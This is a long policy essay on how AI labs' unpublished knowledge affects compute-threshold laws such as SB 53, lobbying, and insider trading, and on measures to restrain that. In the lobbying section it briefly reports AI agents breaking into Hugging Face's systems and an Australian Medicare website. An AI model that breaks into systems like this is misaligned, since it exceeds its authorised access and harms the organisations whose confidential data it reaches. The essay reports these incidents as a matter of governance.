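The SB 1047 row comes from the California Assembly analysis of that bill, and the SB 53 row from Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York row predates the March 2026 amendments.

Under SB 53, a model can cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a lab uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. The total of 9 × 10²⁵ is just below the threshold. If the lab later improves the model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the improved version is covered.

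Anthropic's figure seems to include this later training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that co-founder Sam McCandlish has said it covers reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is less clear how Anthropic counted the computing used to train an older model that a new one was built on, or the computing a large model used to produce training data for a smaller one. Either could push a model over the threshold if the state counted it and Anthropic didn't.

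### Were the models covered anyway?

SB 53 almost certainly still covers Anthropic as a company. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's statement was about most Claude models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates how much computing labs use, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more.

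But some of the law's duties apply to each frontier model separately, including the duty to publish a report on the model's risks at release. Those duties could exclude a Claude model below the threshold. The practical effect may have been small, because Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. EU rules probably cover some of the models that California's definition misses. For example, a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's.

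However, a lab can drop a voluntary practice, and another lab might never adopt it. SB 53 would not apply to a company that learned to build very capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations each, regardless of its revenue.

### What lawmakers were told

Lawmakers had heard that computing power was an imperfect measure. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law focused on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look, update them over time and combine them with other measures. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but said it might miss some powerful models.

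*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), by two outside researchers, forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Such forecasts rely on estimates of how much computing existing models used, because labs seldom confirm the figures. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's post, he considered a figure about four times lower, which would put the models just below California's threshold instead of well above it.

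Officials also couldn't have settled the question by checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU rules nor the US executive order created an independent technical way to verify how much computing power a developer had used or whether it had disclosed every relevant training run.

The evidence shows a knowledge gap, but not that anyone meant to mislead lawmakers. No source shows that Anthropic overstated its models' training compute to a legislature, or that it asked for a threshold of 10²⁶ so that its models would fall below it. The company couldn't have known in September 2025 exactly how it would train every model it released in 2026, though it must have had a better idea than the legislature did.

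Anthropic's draft federal bill is evidence that the company is not planning to avoid regulation. The bill set the threshold for coverage at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover far smaller companies. On 30 November he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

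Four days later, Kaplan's post showed that the difference was less than tenfold for most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic could have used this to defend its bill in October. Its silence seems to have weakened its case, so it probably had commercial reasons for keeping the figure secret. A lower threshold could still benefit Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, which is Sacks's complaint.

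SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the law's definitions need updating. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before the deadline for the first review.

### Lobbying with unpublished results

In at least four cases, including the timing of Anthropic's federal bill, a lab tried to influence a rule while holding relevant information the public didn't have.

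| Request | What the lab had not published | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper to EU officials, September 2022 | GPT-4, already through pretraining | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, August 2024 | The full results of its o1 model | 12 September 2024 |
| OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53, 21 August 2026 | Its agent's breach of an Australian Medicare website | 24 September 2026 |
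| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | How much computing it used to train Claude models | 4 December 2026 |

Billy Perrigo of Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in the same month that it sent the paper, so officials were reading about a model that the company had already far surpassed. This is probably the clearest example of a lab arguing against a stricter rule while it had a stronger model. But OpenAI's main argument was that the law should regulate risky uses rather than general-purpose systems, and that argument doesn't depend on which model is newest. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

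In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. The company already had good evidence that reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. This was relevant because the bill defined covered models by the computing power used to train them. California's legislators didn't have the o1 results when they voted at the end of August, but they passed the bill anyway. OpenAI's advance knowledge therefore can't explain the vote, and o1 had been public for 17 days when Newsom vetoed the bill.

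In the third case, by contrast, OpenAI asked for a stricter law. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, state officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then proposed extending the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

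By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least nine days. An agent that retrieves unpublished data from a government website fits the description fairly well, but the proposal might not have covered the breach if the agent wasn't being trained or tested at the time. Whoever wrote the proposal may not have known about the breach. If they did, that private knowledge may have led the company to support regulation, but California's lawmakers had to consider the request without one of the best examples of why it might be needed.

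### Money and ordinary expertise

A lab can win a political argument without using secret information, because political donations can help elect sympathetic lawmakers. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

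Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost several safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The industry's size and wealth could explain the loss of those provisions even if private test results played no part.

Ordinary expertise is harder to separate from foreknowledge, because the same people often have both. Ziosi explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices partly because they hold much of the technical knowledge. One test is whether a well-informed professor could have made an insider's argument. In 2024, a professor could have told California that reinforcement learning might make a model more capable, but only someone with access to o1 could have said by how much.

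### The evidence against a decisive advantage

Foreknowledge would give labs great power over the rules only if they roughly agreed on what they wanted. Otherwise, their efforts would cancel out. They often disagree. In August 2024, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from companies that opposed the bill, publicly urged him to sign it. Lawmakers could therefore hear from insiders on both sides.

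Labs have also supported rules that would restrict them. In October 2026, Anthropic told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Anthropic's federal draft would allow blocking only for threats of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A lab may support a power that sounds strict but prefer a version that regulators could rarely use.

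Outside experts have played a large part in California's AI laws. A working group that Newsom convened supplied many of the ideas for SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's September 2026 order followed public alarm over AI break-ins and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed.

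A state agency advised by four outside experts made the recommendations that followed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set them out on 18 November. They would let the state set baseline safety standards, order emergency shutdowns and limit AI systems that design their own successors. These proposals go much further than OpenAI's August request, and the incidents that prompted them were public.

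Outside experts still depend on labs for much of their evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a lawmaker who doubted METR's conclusions would have had little evidence to check them against.

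### What would prove it?

Lobbying records can't show whether a lab's advance knowledge changed a rule. Federal filings list how much a company spent, which bills it discussed and which parts of government it approached, but not what its lobbyists said. A convincing case would need dated documents from both the lab and the government.

To prove that a lab used advance knowledge to shape the 10²⁶ threshold, researchers would need an internal plan showing that it expected to train its next models with, say, 8 × 10²⁵ operations. They would also need a letter or draft in which people who had seen the plan asked lawmakers to raise a proposed threshold from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Successive versions of the bill would have to show the change, and lawmakers' notes or testimony would have to link it to the lab's request. Even then, the lab's foreknowledge might have made no difference if universities and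 smaller companies had asked for the same change.

What the lab told the lawmakers would also matter. If it shared the plan in confidence and explained the effect, they made an informed choice, though the public couldn't judge it. If it said that a 10²⁶ threshold would cover all of its leading models when its own plan showed otherwise, that would be evidence of deception. Public records requests could produce the letters and drafts, but the internal plan would probably come out only through a lawsuit, a legislative subpoena or a whistleblower.

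## How could trading and selective disclosure be restrained?

A lab can forbid trades that the law allows and dismiss someone on less evidence than a prosecutor would need. OpenAI, for example, did not need a trial to dismiss the employee who bet on prediction markets. But a lab's rules bind only the people who have agreed to them, so restraining investors, officials and friends of staff requires other measures. The table compares the main options.

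| Measure | Whom it binds | What it stops | How people evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using secrets | Staff and contractors | Any bet based on a secret | Claiming another reason for the bet | Hard to enforce |
| Approval before trades | Staff, often their households | Trades that clash with a known secret | Hidden accounts, friends | Delay and loss of privacy |
| List of forbidden shares | Staff | Bets on the listed companies | Similar companies, sector funds | The list can reveal the secret |
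| Closed periods | Staff | Trades just before expected news | Trading earlier | Staff can't sell for long stretches |
| Preset selling plans | Staff who own lab shares | Choosing when to sell | Cancelling the plan, betting on other assets | Staff can't react to events |
| Identity checks and betting limits | Users of an exchange | Large anonymous bets | Borrowed accounts, foreign exchanges | Less privacy, smaller markets |
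| Simultaneous publication | The lab and those it briefs | Early access for favoured outsiders | Leaks | Slower warnings |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers | Retaliation | Inventing another reason to dismiss someone | Time spent on mistaken reports |

### Which bets do company rules cover?

Most insider trading policies were written when shares were the obvious thing to trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* warns that these policies may not expressly cover prediction markets, although codes of conduct generally protect confidential information. Ropes & Gray's *Prediction Markets and Your Compliance Program* (2026) suggests giving staff clearer rules and examples even where a general code technically covers these bets. Some employees may not know that the rules apply. In March 2026 David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, said that "a myth has spread" that insider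 trading is allowed on prediction markets, according to Pillsbury's *Prediction Markets Insider Trading*.

Intelligize reports that OpenAI's rule bars only trades where inside knowledge creates an unfair advantage. The gun maker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from taking any position in a prediction market connected to the company. OpenAI's rule allows harmless bets, but to enforce it the company has to establish what an employee knew, whereas Smith & Wesson only has to show that the employee placed the bet.

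Even the Smith & Wesson rule would leave a gap at a frontier lab. An OpenAI engineer who has seen a new model's scores could bet that Google will lose the top spot on a leaderboard, and might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the contract is about Google. A lab could close this gap by banning its staff from trading any contracts about AI companies and models. The ban would be a small burden on honest employees, although the markets would lose some of their best-informed forecasters.

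Google's and Meta's rules are easier to examine because US listed companies have to file their insider trading policies with their annual reports. Alphabet, Google's parent, bars all employees from trading options on its shares, and Meta restricts speculative trades in its own stock. Neither restriction stops an engineer from buying put options on a legal publisher's shares, so both companies have to rely on their general bans on using confidential information. Anthropic will probably have to file its policy in early 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to publish one while it stays private.

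Other technology companies and banks have been tightening their rules on employees' use of prediction markets. *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (AppleInsider, 2026) describes limits that Apple disclosed in November. *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has banned its staff from certain prediction markets. *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) found that at least half of the most systemically important US banks limit employees' personal trades on these markets.

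Trading policies also need to cover cryptocurrency explicitly. A policy that mentions only securities might not apply to a bet against bitcoin by someone who knows of a weakness in its cryptography.

### Approval, lists and closed periods

Many banks make employees get approval for personal trades and report their brokerage accounts. A compliance officer can then check each request against a confidential list of companies the bank has inside information about.

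There is some evidence that requiring approval for trades restrains insiders better than restricting trading to set periods. In a 2011 study of company trading policies, Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor found that insiders made 24% of their trades during periods when the policy restricted trading. Insiders made substantially smaller profits at companies where the chief lawyer had to approve trades. Those companies may also have been more careful in other ways, so approval may not explain the whole difference.

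Approving employees' trades would be a lot of work for a lab. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees asked to make ten trades a year, the company would have to decide about 210 requests every trading day. The officer reviewing them would also need to know about projects that the lab hides from most of its own staff. And if the officer refused an engineer's request to sell shares in a publisher, the engineer might guess why.

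A standing trading ban reveals less inside information than a temporary one. A lab could forbid all staff to trade shares in individual software, chip and data companies, but let them buy broad index funds freely. Staff could still trade on what they know through funds that cover a single sector. A study of US takeovers estimated that insiders made at least $212 million of trades a year in this way using exchange-traded funds, so the ban should also cover narrow funds.

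Limiting what each employee is told doesn't remove the need for such rules. After hackers stole data from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company told one of its software managers, Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, that he was working on a breach at an unnamed client. He guessed that the client was Equifax, bought put options on its shares and made more than $75,000. He later pleaded guilty to insider trading.

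Closed periods work best when a company knows its important dates in advance, as it does with quarterly results. A lab with one major launch a month would close trading for about half the year if each period began two weeks before the launch and ended a day after it. If the lab closed trading only before unusually important launches, it would tell thousands of employees that one was coming.

### Preset selling plans

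Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, an employee can adopt a plan to sell shares later if they have no material nonpublic information when they adopt it. The plan sets the amounts, prices and dates, or a formula for them. Suppose an engineer arranges in March to sell 500 shares at the start of each quarter. If a model fails its tests in September, the October sale can still be lawful because the engineer decided on it before the failure.

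In July 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic was considering requiring all its staff to sell shares through such plans. Dong explains that Anthropic hoped to keep sharing information freely inside the company after it went public. Compulsory plans for ordinary staff would be very unusual. Dong cites the law firm Gibson Dunn, which found that only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade exclusively through plans.

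Anthropic adopted a staged lock-up. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (Kramer, 2026) lists releases of up to 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, then up to 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. By early December, news outlets had not reported whether Anthropic had also made preset trading plans compulsory. Once the lock-up releases their shares, staff can choose when to sell unless another rule stops them.

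The delay between adopting a trading plan and the first sale matters. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, later known as Meltdown and Spectre. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, adopted a new trading plan on 30 October and sold about $39 million of shares on 29 November. The public learned of the flaws in early January 2018. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws, and no regulator publicly accused Krzanich of wrongdoing.

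Since February 2023, an SEC rule has made directors and officers wait at least 90 days after adopting a trading plan before trading under it. The rule would have prevented Krzanich from selling under his new plan until 28 January 2018, after the flaws became public. Other employees must wait only 30 days, which is shorter than most of the lead times documented at AI labs. A lab could require six months instead, but it would still have to decide when staff who use unreleased models every day have little enough inside information to adopt a plan.

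Insiders can also use advance knowledge to cancel a planned sale, because keeping shares isn't a trade. The engineer could see an excellent test result, cancel the October sale, and profit when the shares rose. Frequent cancellations can cast doubt on whether someone adopted a plan in good faith, but a lab that wanted to prevent cancellations would need its own rule against them.

These plans also can't cover bets on other assets. An employee paid in shares has an ordinary reason to sell them gradually, whatever the news, but nobody has a similar reason to buy prediction-market contracts on upcoming model releases every quarter. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) warns that it may not be clear how Rule 10b5-1 could work for these contracts, if it can work at all.

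### What central banks have learned

Central bankers also know things that move markets, and the US Federal Reserve has unusually strict rules for its senior officials. Since 2022 the rules have banned them from buying individual shares or holding cryptocurrency. They must generally get approval for trades in permitted investments, give 45 days' notice, and hold what they buy for at least a year. They can't withdraw the notice, so they can't cancel a trade if they learn something new, as people with preset trading plans can. Officials also avoid discussing monetary policy in public for nearly two weeks around each of the eight scheduled meetings a year.

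The Federal Reserve adopted these rules after two regional presidents, Robert Kaplan of Dallas and Eric Rosengren of Boston, left in 2021 amid criticism of their trading. Its inspector general later found that their trades did not break the law but created an appearance of conflict. Breaches have continued. Adriana Kugler resigned as a governor in August 2025, and disclosures published that November showed that she or her husband had traded individual shares in breach of the rules.

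Rules on disclosure can also fail. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, resigned in 2017 over his part in a leak. He admitted that in 2012 he spoke to an analyst who already had confidential details of the Federal Reserve's plans, and that he did not decline to comment.

These cases show that strict rules don't prevent every breach. The public learned about several of the trades because senior officials have to disclose them, but ordinary lab staff have no such duty. A lab could adopt the ban on individual shares, but without some way to check brokerage accounts, it might never learn who had ignored it. It could also limit the strictest rules to a few hundred people with access to unreleased models and launch plans, since most of its staff never agreed to restrictions like those on central bankers.

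### Giving everyone the news at once

Statistical agencies announce well in advance when they will publish important figures. They adopted some of their precautions after scandals. In 1905, investigators found that Edwin Holmes, a statistician at the US Department of Agriculture, had leaked cotton figures to speculators, reportedly by moving a window blind. The department now seals off the area where its staff prepare major crop reports.

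Early access remains a weakness. A 2019 study by Alexander Kurov and colleagues examined 21 US economic announcements that moved markets. For seven of them, prices began moving in the right direction about half an hour before the announcement, and this early movement made up about half of the total price change. The cause could be leaks or better forecasts by traders who collected their own data.

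Until 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics gave ministers and officials its figures up to 24 hours early. Later work by Kurov and colleagues linked tighter release rules to a decline in suspicious price movements before announcements. Ending early access therefore seems more promising than relying on the people who have it to keep quiet.

Ordinary mistakes can also defeat a fixed release time. In August 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was late publishing a revision to its employment figures, and several financial firms got the number by telephone before it was published. In November 2025, Britain's budget watchdog put its forecasts online at a guessable web address about 40 minutes before the chancellor's speech, and its chairman resigned.

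AI results are harder to schedule than employment figures, which come out every month whether they are good or bad. A researcher may find a dangerous ability at any time, and the result may take weeks to interpret. A lab could still publish a fixed set of measurements every quarter, including its best internal model's test scores. A score obtained at a random point in the quarter would then be published about 45 days later on average, and never much more than three months later. GPT-4's early users inside OpenAI had a longer lead over the public than that.

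If a lab published bulletins of its results on fixed tests at fixed dates, it couldn't release only the good results, and the timing of publication would reveal nothing. But rivals would learn more, and staff could still trade in the weeks before each bulletin. The tests would also become less informative as models improve, so someone outside the lab should help decide when to replace them.

If a finding can't wait, a lab could publish it in a single public statement after the US stock market closes. Investors would then have several hours to understand the news before normal trading resumed, although some shares trade after hours. This wouldn't work for bitcoin, which trades around the clock.

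### Can exchanges catch insiders?

Prediction market operators can see every bet and have started to scrutinize them more closely. Intelligize reports that Polymarket tightened its monitoring within a week of the charges over the Venezuela bets. But operators have mixed incentives, because they earn money from trading and informed bets make their markets' forecasts more accurate.

Limits on bet size could help even when an exchange can't identify insiders. If Polymarket had capped each account at $1,000, the 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser could have staked at most $13,000 in total instead of $309,486. A determined trader could have opened hundreds of wallets, so a cap is useful only if the exchange also checks who owns each account. Labs could give exchanges a protected list of staff to block from contracts about AI, although the list wouldn't include employees' friends.

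Whether a fine deters people depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose a bet would win $4,000, and anyone caught loses the winnings and pays a $20,000 fine, the amount Kalshi fined the YouTube editor. The bet is worth making if the chance of being caught is below one in six. If a lab employee would instead lose $1 million of unvested stock, the bet is worth making only if that chance is below about 0.4%. A lab's threat of dismissal can therefore be a much stronger deterrent than an exchange's fine, but it does little to deter a contractor or a flatmate.

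Outside firms also need rules, because accountants, lawyers and bankers who work for a lab may see its secrets without signing its staff policy. Parisi (2026), in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, mentions allegations that an employee of the accounting firm KPMG used inside information to profit on prediction markets.

### Protecting people who report misuse

Colleagues may notice misuse that no exchange can detect, such as someone who keeps opening a launch calendar they don't need. US law protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC and bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which they said discouraged staff from going to regulators.

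The SEC and the CFTC pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money they collect, but only in cases with penalties above $1 million. The $13,000 won betting on GPT-5.2 would fall far short, even if a court took the winnings and added a penalty of three times as much. A colleague who reported such a bet would risk their career for no reward. Labs could reduce that risk by letting staff report to an outside lawyer who passes on the evidence without naming them.

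Whistleblowers' legal protection also depends on who receives the information. An employee who gives the SEC evidence of insider trading is much better protected than one who sends model results to a journalist. California's SB 53 protects some reports about catastrophic risk, but a bet on a launch date is not a catastrophic risk. Labs should therefore tell staff in advance which outside bodies they can approach about trading.

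### When a finding isn't safe to publish

Suppose an unreleased model discovers how to forge software updates for pacemakers made by a listed company. Publishing the method could kill patients, the company needs three months to fix the flaw, and its shares will probably fall by 20% when the news comes out. A lab could handle the finding like this:

1. On the first day, it records who knows and when they learned. EU law already requires listed companies to keep such lists. It also gives a regulator a hash of the finding, so nobody can alter the record later.
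2. It immediately bars everyone on the list from trading medical-device shares, narrow health funds and related prediction contracts. The lab's own finance team stops too, since US fraud law might not prevent the lab from trading on its own secret.
3. Once a second team has confirmed the flaw, the lab tells the manufacturer and the responsible government agency in confidence. The manufacturer restricts its own insiders and suspends any share buyback.
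4. The lab sets a publication date 90 days away, a period that Google's security researchers commonly give software makers. Only an outside reviewer can extend it.
5. The lab, the manufacturer and the agency agree on a short statement to release if the secret leaks. It tells patients what to do but doesn't describe the method.
6. On the chosen date, they publish after the market closes, without calling investors first. People on the list wait one full trading day before they can trade again.
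7. A regulator compares the list with trades made during the 90 days, and the lab publishes a timeline.

The trading ban comes before confirmation because it does little harm. If the finding turns out to be wrong, a few dozen people will have been unable to trade some shares for a week, whereas a mistaken public announcement could wipe billions off the manufacturer's value and frighten patients into refusing treatment.

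The longer a delay lasts, the more likely someone is to leak the secret or trade on it. In an invented example, if 60 people know and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking or trading in any week, the chance that at least one does so is about 7.5% over 13 weeks and 14% over 26. An extension should therefore require a reason, and the reviewer would have to weigh the added risk against the number of pacemakers still waiting for the fix.

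Under this procedure, ordinary investors who bought the manufacturer's shares during the 90 days would still pay too much, while those who sold would benefit by luck. The procedure can stop insiders from trading on what they know, but only earlier publication could protect the buyers.

A lab could also misuse the procedure to hide commercially awkward news, such as a disappointing model before a share sale. The outside reviewer should therefore ask how publication would harm people other than the lab and its shareholders. An assessor already working inside the lab could judge this quickly, but the lab should not be able to overrule the assessor.
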